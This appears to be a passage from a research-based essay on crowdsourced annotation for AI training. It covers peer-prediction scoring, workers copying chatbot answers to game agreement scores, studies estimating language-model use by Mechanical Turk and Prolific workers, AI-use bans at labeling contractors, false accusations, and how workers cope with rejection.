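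Unlike Prelec's rule, this one needs no predictions and works with only a few people per question. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, for two-choice questions, no other equilibrium pays workers more than the one in which they all make a full effort and answer honestly, even if some are more able than others. They also show that this is essentially the only equilibrium if each question has a small chance of being answered by a trusted worker. The requester doesn't need to know who the trusted workers are.

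The rule can reward graders for misreporting when they use a scale. If one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, a second is more likely than usual to give it a 2, so graders could raise their own scores by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. A scale that runs from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better" could well have the same problem.

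Their solution, the correlated agreement rule, changes what counts as agreement. Answers a and b agree if they occur together on one question more often than chance would produce:

P(a, b) > P(a) × P(b)

A 1 and a 2 may therefore count as agreeing, which removes the gain from merging them. The rest of the calculation is the same. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies earns more on average than honesty, although some may earn as much. They also prove that anyone who answers without looking at the item scores zero on average.

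These guarantees cover average scores, so they apply directly only if pay rises linearly with the score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that requesters usually prefer other payment rules. A worker who gets a bonus only for scoring above a cut-off might have the best chance of earning it by giving answers whose scores are lower on average but vary more.

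### When workers share a chatbot's answers

The proofs also assume that workers can only examine the item or answer without any information about it. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better by coordinating on some other signal. A language model's answers are an obvious candidate, since they vary from item to item and everyone can get them in seconds.

Take a batch of two-choice items in which each answer is right half the time. Honest workers are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. A language model is right 90% of the time and gives everyone who asks the same answers. Two honest workers agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. A copier agrees with an honest worker on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and two copiers agree on all of them. Across different questions, each pair matches half the time. The scores are therefore:

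- Honest worker among honest workers: 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18
- Copier among honest workers: 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24
- Copier among copiers: 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50

Copying the model pays best even for the first worker to try it. Honest workers all aim for the same right answers but make some mistakes. The model makes fewer, so a worker who copies it agrees with the others more often than they agree with one another. In this example, a lone copier gains whenever the model is more accurate than the workers. Once everyone copies, the model's accuracy no longer affects their scores. They would still score 0.50 if the model were right only half the time, as long as it gave them all the same answers and used both options equally.

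If the requester only wants correct answers, the copier in this example supplies better ones, though the requester could get them directly from the model for much less. The problem is more serious if the requester is paying for human judgment, because this score is highest when workers don't use their own judgment.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a correction in which the requester first labels the questions with a language model. When measuring agreement between workers' answers to different questions, the requester compares only questions that the model gave the same label. This removes the credit for agreement that the model's label could explain.

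Suppose the requester's model gives the same answers as the copiers' model. Among questions it labels A, honest workers say A 74% of the time. Two honest workers still agree 68% of the time on the same question, and their answers to different questions from this group match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time. Copiers say A to every question in the group, so they match an honest worker 74% of the time whether the questions are the same or different. By symmetry, the figures are the same for questions labelled B.

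| | Agree on the same question | Agree on different questions with the same model label | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 |
| Copier and honest worker | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Honest work now pays better, but its score has fallen from 0.18 to about 0.065, so luck matters more. With one comparison per question, an honest worker would need to answer about 60 questions for the original score to be two standard errors above zero, and about 360 for the corrected score. Averaging over more comparisons reduces both numbers.

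### Testing the corrected score

Zhang and colleagues tried this on two sets of subjective labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers judged each comment, and each worker judged 73 comments on average. In the other, people recruited through Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Two ordinary annotators and two experts rated each pair.

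Nobody knew which real workers had cheated, so the researchers treated the existing labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the workers were copiers, who always gave a language model's label. Up to another 20% answered at random, and up to another 20% gave the most common label on nine questions out of ten and guessed on the rest.

The table shows each method's chance of ranking a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheater when the copiers used GPT-4. Ranking at random would score 0.50.

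| Labels | Simple matching | Correlated agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred response | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction made a large difference only for preferences. It also made the score more reliable. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheaters above real workers more often than not. The corresponding cutoff for the corrected score was 0.77. Another standard method, which estimates each worker's error rates and the right answers together, did better than the corrected score on preferences when the copiers used GPT-3.5 or one of two small models.

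These are good results for a method that needs no correct answers. Labelling half of the questions with a model was also enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly all cases. But even a score of 0.85 means a cheater outranks an original worker about one time in seven, and some original workers scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these workers may also have cheated or had unusually hard questions. A requester can't tell which, so rejecting everyone with a low score would deny some careful people their pay.

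In the experiments, copied answers didn't cancel out as fully as in the worked example, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the requester's labels only partly match the copiers'. In the preference data, two sets of GPT-4 answers remained more closely related than two sets of human answers, even after correcting for a third set from GPT-4. If everyone had copied GPT-4, they could therefore have outscored honest workers. This was the only such case among the models and datasets tested, but it involved the strongest model and the task most like the work that trains chatbots.

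A copier may also use a different model from the requester's. Suppose a second model is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. A worker who copies it while the others answer honestly gets a corrected score of 0.086, compared with 0.065 for an honest worker, and two workers who copy it score 0.295. Real models share some mistakes, so the gain from copying would probably be smaller. Zhang and colleagues recommend calculating the score separately with each model that workers might be using and taking the lowest result. This method worked well when the copiers chose between two models and the requester had both.

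They are less concerned about cheaters who each use a different model, because these cheaters would agree with few other workers and so stand out. This is plausible if the models predict human answers poorly. In the worked example, however, a lone copier agrees with honest workers more often than honest workers agree with each other, so the usual methods would rate the copier as the best worker. The five models in the study were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all now old. A cheater using a newer model that predicts people's judgments better would be harder to catch.

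Workers who mix their own views with a model's are another difficulty. In the worked example, someone who works honestly on half the questions and copies the model's answers on the rest gets a corrected score of 0.032, the same as an honest worker who is right 65% of the time. A worker could also examine each question and combine the two opinions, for instance by answering "yes" if either they or the model would. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of blending can score higher than honest work when the models' answers have something in common that the requester's labels don't capture. They consider it an unlikely form of cheating because the worker has already made the effort. But an annotator who reads both responses, asks a chatbot and then reconsiders may be trying to give a better answer, and may not think of this as cheating.

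The correction does nothing about workers who copy from each other. Suppose that a fifth of the workers share the answers of one person, who works honestly and is right 80% of the time. They agree with each other on every question, which the requester's model doesn't account for. Their corrected score averages about 0.13, twice that of the honest workers, although only one of them does any work. Pairing workers at random limits the gain, and a check for near-identical sets of answers would probably catch the copying. Dasgupta and Ghosh considered checking a random sample of answers against known ones too wasteful to provide the right incentives. Shnayder and colleagues cite later work that recommends such checks, because workers can't pass them just by agreeing with each other.

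Even without cheating, the score can be unfair to people with unusual views. It pools everyone's answers to estimate how they relate, which assumes that workers are alike. Suppose most workers find a certain kind of insult offensive, while a minority hear it as friendly teasing among themselves. On those comments, an honest member of that minority will agree with others less often than chance would predict, and will lose points. This problem didn't arise in the candy game because everyone's candy came from the same house.

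### How AI developers use agreement

AI developers can also use agreement to decide whom to hire or keep. One of the best-documented examples in Coyne's survey is InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, which OpenAI described in a 2022 paper. OpenAI compared applicants' labels with its researchers' own and set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so the test was reasonable for their purpose, but it would be a poor one for a developer who wanted to know what the public thinks.

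A cut-off like this can turn a small difference in agreement into a large difference in who is hired. Suppose 70% of applicants tend to share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 80% of test items, while the other 30% agree on 70%. If the test has 100 items and the cut-off is strict, about 91% of the first group would pass but only 16% of the second. The second group would then make up 7% of the people hired, though it was 30% of the applicants. Applicants also have a reason to guess what the researchers think, just as workers on an agreement bonus guess what the majority will say.

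Anthropic, by contrast, banned a small number of workers that year for very poor data but didn't otherwise filter on agreement. It chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers hoped that a larger and more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checks. This approach leaves room for real disagreement but also makes careless answers harder to recognise.

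Unclear instructions make agreement even harder to interpret. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that annotators could take this as asking about company policy, community standards or their own judgment, and he thinks such ambiguity may partly explain why annotators often disagree. A bonus for agreement would give them a reason to choose whichever reading they thought was most common. Agreement would rise, but the developer still wouldn't know which reading they had used.

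Choosing which annotators to keep can change the labels substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing annotators who gave highly inconsistent answers reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They selected people for consistency, not for agreement with others, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of an agreement cut-off. A developer can instead use jury learning, which Coyne describes. It models each annotator separately and lets the developer choose which groups should decide a question, and in what proportions. The developer then has to be open about whose views count, and annotators don't need to guess what others will say.

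## Banning language models from annotation work

Six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they estimate that workers used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

They chose this task because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. An earlier team had also used the same task before ChatGPT existed, so there were summaries that only people could have written. The researchers trained a classifier on the original abstracts, 128 of these human summaries and 320 summaries that they generated with ChatGPT. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had recognised only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries. The new classifier was right about 99% of the time on test summaries, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

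The estimate is based on only 46 summaries from 44 workers. The classifier gave 21 summaries a probability above 50% of being model-written, and 15 of those a probability above 98%. The range from 33% to 46% comes from the choice of cut-off and doesn't include sampling error. Together, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures run from 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records gave some support to the classifier. It classified as human-written all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, although there was a 12% chance of this even if its labels were unrelated to pasting. The pasted summaries are better evidence. Thirteen of them shared little text with the abstract, so the pasted words must have come from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of these 13 as machine-written, compared with five of the other 28 pasted summaries.

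### Requests and hurdles

In July 2023 a larger team, including two people from Prolific, tested whether workers would stop using language models if asked. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) first gave the same task to 168 Prolific workers without mentioning language models, and estimated that about a third of the summaries came from a model.

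They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, about 80 to each. Some workers got no request about models. Others got an indirect request to summarise the abstract in their own words, or a direct one not to use ChatGPT or other AI, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring them. Within each of these three groups, some workers saw the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy its text, some had copying and pasting disabled, and the rest faced neither hurdle. The table shows the estimated share of summaries that came from a model.

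| | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | No copying and pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On its own, the direct request lowered the estimate by less than 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. Averaging over the rows and columns gives more precise estimates because each comparison then uses hundreds of workers. On these averages, the direct request lowered model use by about 6 points, the image by 8 and the block on pasting by 7. The indirect request lowered it by only 2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Model use fell by nearly half only when the direct request was combined with the image or the block on pasting, and even then about one summary in six seemed to come from a model.

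The direct request had a much larger effect on what workers admitted. Without any rule, 15.8% said afterwards that they had used ChatGPT for the task, compared with only 3.0% under the direct request with no hurdle, although the classifier's estimate hardly changed. Some workers had presumably complied, but others were probably just less willing to admit using it. In the whole experiment, 31 workers left strong signs of model use, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it. Requesters who check on a ban by asking workers whether they followed it will probably overestimate how well it works.

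The hurdles reduced model use by making it less convenient. Across the experiment, workers who admitted using a model spent 22% less time on the task than those who didn't. With fixed pay per task, that time saving raises hourly earnings by 28%. In the versions with a hurdle, the researchers found no significant time saving. But hurdles can stop working when the technology changes. ChatGPT couldn't read images during the experiment, and OpenAI added this feature two months later. A worker who faces the image hurdle today can give the chatbot a screenshot.

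The suspected model summaries were more alike than the others, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity compared with 27.1%. Some of this difference arises because the classifier selected texts with ChatGPT's usual phrasing, which makes them similar to each other. But summaries would also be expected to be more uniform if many workers consulted the same model, and that uniformity matters a lot to a requester who wants to know how different people would summarise something.

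The model's summaries were better for requesters who cared only about quality. The earlier team had listed the keywords that carried each abstract's essential information. Suspected model summaries kept 40.1% of them, compared with 31.2% for the rest. The final version of the study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), found that directly asking workers not to use AI reduced the share of keywords they kept by 5.8%. Neither the indirect request nor the hurdles had a detectable effect on that share.

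The fall in model use explains very little of this loss. If 6% of workers switched from summaries that kept 40% of the keywords to summaries that kept 31%, the average would fall by only about half a percentage point. The loss was also about the same among summaries that the classifier attributed to people. The researchers suspect that workers who were told to avoid AI also became reluctant to copy useful phrases from the abstract. The wording may have contributed too. Workers who got no request read that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them. The direct request replaced that sentence, so workers who got the request may have worried more about seeming human than about writing a good summary.

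### Estimates from 2025

By 2025 the rate of model use seemed to depend heavily on where a requester recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They paid $15 an hour and accepted only people with approval ratings above 98%. They looked for model use mostly in people's behavior rather than their writing, and flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

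The Prolific figures do not show that model use fell from a third to 8% in two years, because the drone survey asked for short answers about people's own opinions, which are less work than summarising a medical paper, and used a different detection method. The Mechanical Turk figure may also not reflect many separate people taking the same shortcut. About 41% of those participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together, or one person may have held several accounts.

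Another 50 people on Prolific took the same survey with a request not to use AI, and Xu and Malkin flagged none of them. The difference between four people and none could easily be chance. If the request had no effect, a gap this large would still occur about 12% of the time. The result looks more encouraging than the 2023 one, but with none flagged out of 50, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

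On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin tested a block on copying and pasting. They estimated that at least 27.5% of the 51 participants may still have used a model. The page recorded no keystrokes for 14%, which suggests that they had altered or switched off the blocking code. The block removed an easy way to produce an acceptable answer without giving participants a better reason to write one, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

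### What researchers do when they suspect a model

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of these 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. This figure doesn't measure how many workers use models, since it counts researchers who found even one suspicious answer among thousands and misses any use that went undetected. People worried about the problem were probably also more likely to take the survey. More experienced researchers were more likely to have reported such answers, at 60% of those with over five years of crowdsourcing experience. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

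Before collecting their data, 41 of the 44 had expected that workers might use models, and 31 had taken precautions. The most common precautions were warnings, which 21 had used, and attention checks. Ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had added CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Of the ten who had expected the problem but done nothing, five had been unsure what to do.

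The researchers relied mainly on their own impressions to identify these answers. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Nineteen noticed answers that were too fluent or generic, and 14 noticed that several workers had written nearly the same thing. Only five used automated detectors. Nine had workers volunteer that they had used AI, which is much firmer evidence.

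Speed is a popular but not very dependable sign of model use. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, self-reported model users were faster. In the drone survey, the median time was 607 seconds for suspected model users and 372 seconds for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Consulting a chatbot for every question takes time, and some people may leave the survey open while doing other things. A minimum completion time would miss these workers and flag people who read and type quickly.

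Researchers did not agree on what to do next. Some handled different answers in different ways, so the numbers below add up to more than 44.

| What they did with the answers | Researchers | What they did about the workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded them | 25 | Rejected their work | 17 |
| Kept them with a label | 12 | Blocked them | 17 |
| Analysed them separately | 11 | Withheld payment | 7 |
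| Kept them like any others | 6 | Took no action | 13 |

One worker could therefore lose their pay for a suspicious paragraph that would have no consequences for another. The six researchers who kept the answers and treated them like any others may also have published them as human writing, or passed them on to people who thought a human had written them.

### A click leaves no style

Nearly all of this evidence concerns written text. The most important labels for training chatbots are often clicks, and a click on "response A is better" has no vocabulary or punctuation to inspect. No published study appears to measure how often annotators use language models to make preference labels. Even the scoring method from the last section, which discounts agreement that a model's labels could explain, has been tested only against simulated copiers.

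Measuring it would be difficult because honest annotators often agree with a model. Suppose that annotators working alone choose the same response as a particular chatbot 70% of the time, and that a share s of annotators copy its choice. The overall agreement will be

0.7 + 0.3s.

If annotators' answers match a chatbot's 76% of the time, 20% of the annotators may be copying from it. But if honest annotators would also have matched it 76% of the time on this batch, nobody is copying. To distinguish these cases, the requester needs to know the honest rate, and measuring it requires annotators who certainly worked without a chatbot, such as people under supervision.

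Recording what annotators do on the page could help detect chatbot use. Someone who copies a user's question and both responses, switches to another window and comes back with a choice has probably asked a chatbot. But an annotator could take a screenshot instead of copying, and many have to leave the page to check facts. Xu and Malkin found that switching tabs was a poor sign of model use even in a survey that required no research.

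Their survey also suggests that rates of model use in writing tasks may not carry over to tasks where people choose an answer. One multiple-choice question tested whether people had understood a paragraph. All three chatbots the researchers tried got it right, but only 67% of suspected model users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. Many of the suspected users had probably answered this question themselves without paying much attention, though Xu and Malkin couldn't tell which multiple-choice answers came from a model. Some annotators may likewise choose the response they prefer more or less at random and have a chatbot write the explanation.

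The opposite may happen when the two responses are long, because the annotator has to read a lot before making one click. A chatbot could then save more time on the choice than on a two-line explanation. Veselovsky and colleagues expected workers to use models for multiple-choice tasks as the technology improved, because the financial incentive is the same. This is plausible, but their experiments tested only summaries. The 33% figure can't be assumed to apply to preference labels, and the lack of a figure for those labels isn't evidence that the practice is rare.

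### Bans at AI companies

For the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and interviewed three people who worked on OpenAI projects. All three said the projects forbade reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI. Two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One of them said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and that nothing else would get a contractor removed as quickly. This is one worker's impression and can't be turned into a rate, but it suggests that removals are fairly common.

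According to one of the documents, reviewers must catch contractors who use AI, but they may not run the work through GPTZero or any other detector, because detectors are unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves either, even to correct their grammar or translate their comments. They are supposed to look at the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not rely on any single sign, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots or very fast work. In Slack channels for advice, contractors often post an example and ask each other whether it is AI, and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes.

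Reviewers must also not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make it easier to hide language model use the next time. This is a reasonable concern, since someone who learns that dashes gave them away can delete the dashes. But the secrecy also makes it hard for an innocent person to defend themselves. Workers who see the expected answer to a gold question can object if it is wrong, but a contractor who knows only that someone doubts their "authenticity", the word used in a termination letter shared with Cox, has nothing specific to dispute.

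Two of the contractors worked through Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes experts once it confirms they have done so. It also said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, but it didn't give an error rate or explain what counts as confirmation.

The contractor who shared the letter admitted using AI, saying they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Their motive differs from that of a crowdworker who hurries because pay is fixed per item. Hourly workers earn nothing extra by finishing early, unless they have a target or time limit to meet. But a chatbot can still make their work less tiring, so hourly pay doesn't remove the temptation to use one.

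In 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about a Scale AI programme that supplied training data to Google. According to Landymore's Futurism article, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the programme was supposed to use experts in various fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, it received large amounts of what the documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and explanations of reasoning that contributors had generated with GPT. Former contractors said that many of the people responsible still got paid because there were too few staff to catch them. Some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

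A former manager blamed poor vetting. Clients asked for people with particular degrees, but the manager said nobody checked whether contributors had them. Memos advised supervisors to test submissions with ZeroGPT, an automated detector of the kind that reviewers on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use. Other memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such bans would exclude honest workers in those countries, and spammers could get around them with a VPN.

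A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards for removing spam before any data reached customers. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can receive a lot of spam and still filter most of it out. The published reports don't establish how much of the spam reached Google or affected its models.

### False accusations

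Some false accusations are unavoidable when the evidence is a person's writing style. Many people write formally, use dashes or follow a template, and people who work in a second language may use a grammar checker whose changes show in the text. Xu and Malkin had two raters judge which survey answers seemed to come from a model. The raters suspected six people whose copying, pasting and self-reports gave no sign of using one. Nobody had watched the answers being written, so the raters could have been right or wrong about these six.

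The 2023 Prolific experiment gives a rough idea of how often a classifier might wrongly flag work outside the laboratory. Veselovsky and colleagues found that the classifier flagged 9% of the summaries from workers who hadn't copied and pasted any text. A few of these workers may have retyped a chatbot's answer, but retyping saves little time, so many of the flags were probably mistakes.

The number of false accusations depends on how common model use is, as well as on the quality of the detector. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of the people who use a model and 5% of those who don't. The table shows what would happen among 1,000 workers at rates of use like those above.

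| Share using a model | Correctly accused | Wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 756 | 8 | 1% |
| 33% | 297 | 34 | 10% |
| 8% | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |

If a ban on language models works, its enforcement becomes less reliable. As fewer workers use models, honest workers make up a larger share of those a reviewer flags, even though the reviewer is no worse at detecting model use. A reviewer who learned to spot it on a project where it was common may be overconfident on one where it is rare.

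Checking more of each person's work can help or hurt, depending on the rule for removing people. If an honest worker has a 1% chance of a false flag on each item, the chance of at least one flag in 200 items is 87%, so removing people after a single flag would eventually remove nearly everyone. Judging the overall pattern, as OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to do, is much safer if the mistakes are independent. But if the reviewer reacts to someone's normal prose style, every item will show the same misleading sign, and 200 items will be hardly better evidence than ten.

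False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because workers compare the risk of removal for copying with the risk for honest work. In the example at the start, copying from a model earned about $24 an hour more than honest work, even with ten gold questions. If honest workers are never removed, a 0.8% chance of removal for each hour of copying would deter a worker who expects to lose $3,000 in future earnings if removed, so a ban could work with fairly poor detection. If honest workers face a 0.5% chance of removal each hour, the chance for copiers has to be 1.3% to have the same effect.

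As with failed attention checks, a requester who is unsure can drop the suspicious answers and still pay the worker. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including workers they suspected of using AI, and had promised beforehand that admitting AI use would not affect pay. Such a promise gives workers less reason to lie, though none of the people flagged on Prolific admitted using AI.

### Allowing models openly

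Some requesters don't need a ban. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when workers could acceptably use a language model, only 14 of the 120 who answered said never. About half accepted limited use in some situations, most often to correct grammar or polish the worker's own answer. A third accepted unrestricted use in some studies, mainly those about how people use AI. A requester who allows some uses has to say which ones, because workers used to a spellchecker may not think of it as AI. Workers can then report what they used without risking their pay, and the requester can compare answers written with and without help.

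Some AI developers already let annotators use language models when labeling preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI let annotators consult search engines and chatbots while comparing responses. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and get a language model to run computer code and check the result. They were not allowed to leave the whole decision to a model, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

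The company compared three annotation setups by training a reward model on the labels from each and averaging its scores on several benchmarks. The starting model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. When annotators also got model-written notes on the type of task and what a good response should contain, the score rose to 72.1. With the notes, the outside tools and the full instructions, it reached 74.2. The three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them, so differences between batches could explain the smallest gain but are less likely to explain the largest. The comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots on the largest gain from that of search engines or better instructions.

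Help of this kind makes most sense where an answer can be checked. A model that runs code gives the annotator evidence that they couldn't get by reading it. On a matter of opinion, the model can only offer another opinion, and people may adopt it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on subjective tasks with 350 crowdworkers, who made 7,000 annotations. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and others did not.

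The model's suggestions didn't make workers faster, but they did make them more confident. Workers often accepted the suggested labels, which significantly changed how often each label was used. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can point out something the worker missed. But a subjective question can have several reasonable answers, and the suggestions may then just replace a range of human answers with the model's.

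When annotators defer to a model's suggestions, their labels also make the model look better than it is. Suppose that people working alone agree with a model on 70% of items. If they see its suggestions and switch to its answer on a third of the disagreements, agreement rises to 80%. A developer who uses these labels to test the model will measure 80% accuracy instead of 70%, and may not notice the error because people approved every label. Schroeder and colleagues found this kind of inflation in their own data.

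One way to limit the problem is to collect the annotator's judgment before offering AI help. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did this with 599 people on Prolific, who judged whether AI assistants had revealed private information in emails and other actions taken for a user. Annotators read two possible responses, marked whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something necessary, chose the better one and explained why in writing. After they submitted these answers, the page showed an AI-generated comparison that listed the information in each response and what appeared in only one of them. It included no assessment of whether any of the information was private or relevant. Annotators could then change their answers.

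A person who forms a view before seeing the list can use it to catch an oversight, while someone who sees it first may look only at what it mentions. Leaving out any verdict should also help, although the choice of what to list can still direct people's attention. A requester who keeps the answers from before and after people see the list can check how often it changed them, and can go back to the first set if it changed too many.

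Language models had also helped select the dataset's response pairs before annotators saw them. Each pair had to pass several tests by three models, and most of the models' comparisons had to favour the same response, so annotators never saw pairs on which the models were evenly split. This filtering probably made the choices clearer and may have helped annotators agree on the better response 78% of the time, but it also excluded cases where human judgment might have been most useful.

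Asking annotators for an answer first also doesn't stop them from consulting a chatbot in another window. To catch careless work, Tamber and colleagues had a language model check the written explanations, then reviewed the worst annotators themselves. They removed all the work of those they judged to be poor. This process can catch vague or rushed explanations, but it might well miss a specific and sensible one pasted from a chatbot.

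## How workers respond to rejection and removal

A worker who fails a check often loses access to other tasks as well as the payment. Requesters on Mechanical Turk could exclude workers whose approval rate, the percentage of their submitted tasks that requesters had approved, was below a chosen level. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) reports that even a rate in the low 90s locked workers out of most tasks.

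New workers had the most to fear from rejection, because one bad batch made up a large part of their record. The table shows how 30 rejections from one requester would affect workers with perfect records.

| Tasks approved before | Approval rate after 30 rejections | Further approvals needed to reach 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.3% | 970 |
| 1,000 | 97.1% | 470 |
| 5,000 | 99.4% | none |

If the 30 tasks paid 10 cents each, the newest of these workers loses $3 in pay. If the tasks still open to that worker take a minute each and pay $3 an hour instead of the usual $6, getting back to 98% takes about 16 hours. The worker loses another $48.50 in that time, or about $1.60 for each rejection. Irani and Silberman point out in *Turkopticon* (2013) that workers need more approved tasks to raise their rate, but the low rate has closed many of those tasks to them.

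Irani and Silberman asked 67 workers what a workers' bill of rights should contain, and 35 said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. The question invited complaints, so the share among all workers may well have been lower. Workers could write to the requester, but the requester didn't have to answer. One large requester said that reading an email cost more than the work it was about. If an item pays 10 cents, 12 seconds of a manager's time at $30 an hour costs as much as the item. The head of a crowdsourcing startup said his team might change how it marked answers if many people complained, but it rarely reversed earlier decisions. In *Taking Rejection Personally*, an ethical analysis of the rejection process, Johnstone and Tate (2018) concluded that the process favoured requesters and left workers little recourse.

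### Avoiding risky work

In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) studied how workers dealt with the risk of rejection. They had 391 US workers comment on parts of Mechanical Turk's participation agreement, and 437 of the 1,092 comments concerned rejection. These comments are more useful as descriptions of what workers did to avoid rejection than as a measure of how common it was, since 303 of the 437 came from two discussion threads about requesters' rights over rejected work.

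Commenters accepted that requesters should be able to reject careless or dishonest work, but objected to losing pay through mistakes in the task itself. One worker entered the completion code that a survey had supplied, and the requester rejected it as an old code. Another lost pay for skipping a translation section that did not exist. Requesters often gave no reason for a rejection, so workers who had made a real mistake couldn't learn from it.

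Workers responded by avoiding requesters they didn't know, who might be inexperienced or might have a bad reputation under another name. They also preferred short tasks with clear standards to long or vague ones. Avoiding a risky task can make sense even when it pays much better. Suppose a familiar task pays 50 cents and carries a 1% risk of rejection, while an unfamiliar one takes the same time, pays 70 cents and carries a 10% risk. The unfamiliar task has higher expected pay (63 cents compared with 49.5), but the familiar one is the better choice if each rejection also costs the worker more than $1.50 in future earnings. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, found that they preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high pay they might not get.

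A requester with a difficult, ambiguous task may lose careful workers first, because workers with the best records have the most to lose from a rejection and the most other work to choose from.

Fear of rejection also affected how people worked. One commenter used a character counter to exceed the minimum by 50 characters. Another said that many workers spent hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections, time that could have gone into better work. Annotators who fear rejection have a reason to give the answer the reviewer seems to want. An agreement bonus creates a similar incentive, except that annotators try to guess the majority's opinion instead of one reviewer's.

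McInnis and colleagues didn't measure how often workers avoided ambiguous tasks, or whether this left those tasks short of workers. They acknowledge that their commenters may have been unusually unhappy. 90% of the commenters rated their trust in Mechanical Turk at or below the midpoint of a five-point scale.

### Turkopticon and worker networks

Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser extension, so that Mechanical Turk workers could warn each other about requesters. It put a button beside each requester's name, and hovering over it showed other workers' average scores for how well the requester answered messages, how well they paid for the time a task took, how fairly they approved or rejected work, and how promptly they paid. Reviewers also had to write a comment, which helped others decide whether to believe them. The site partly hid reviewers' email addresses because some feared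 retaliation. Requesters tried to post flattering reviews of themselves, and Irani and Silberman eventually recruited some of the most prolific reviewers as moderators.

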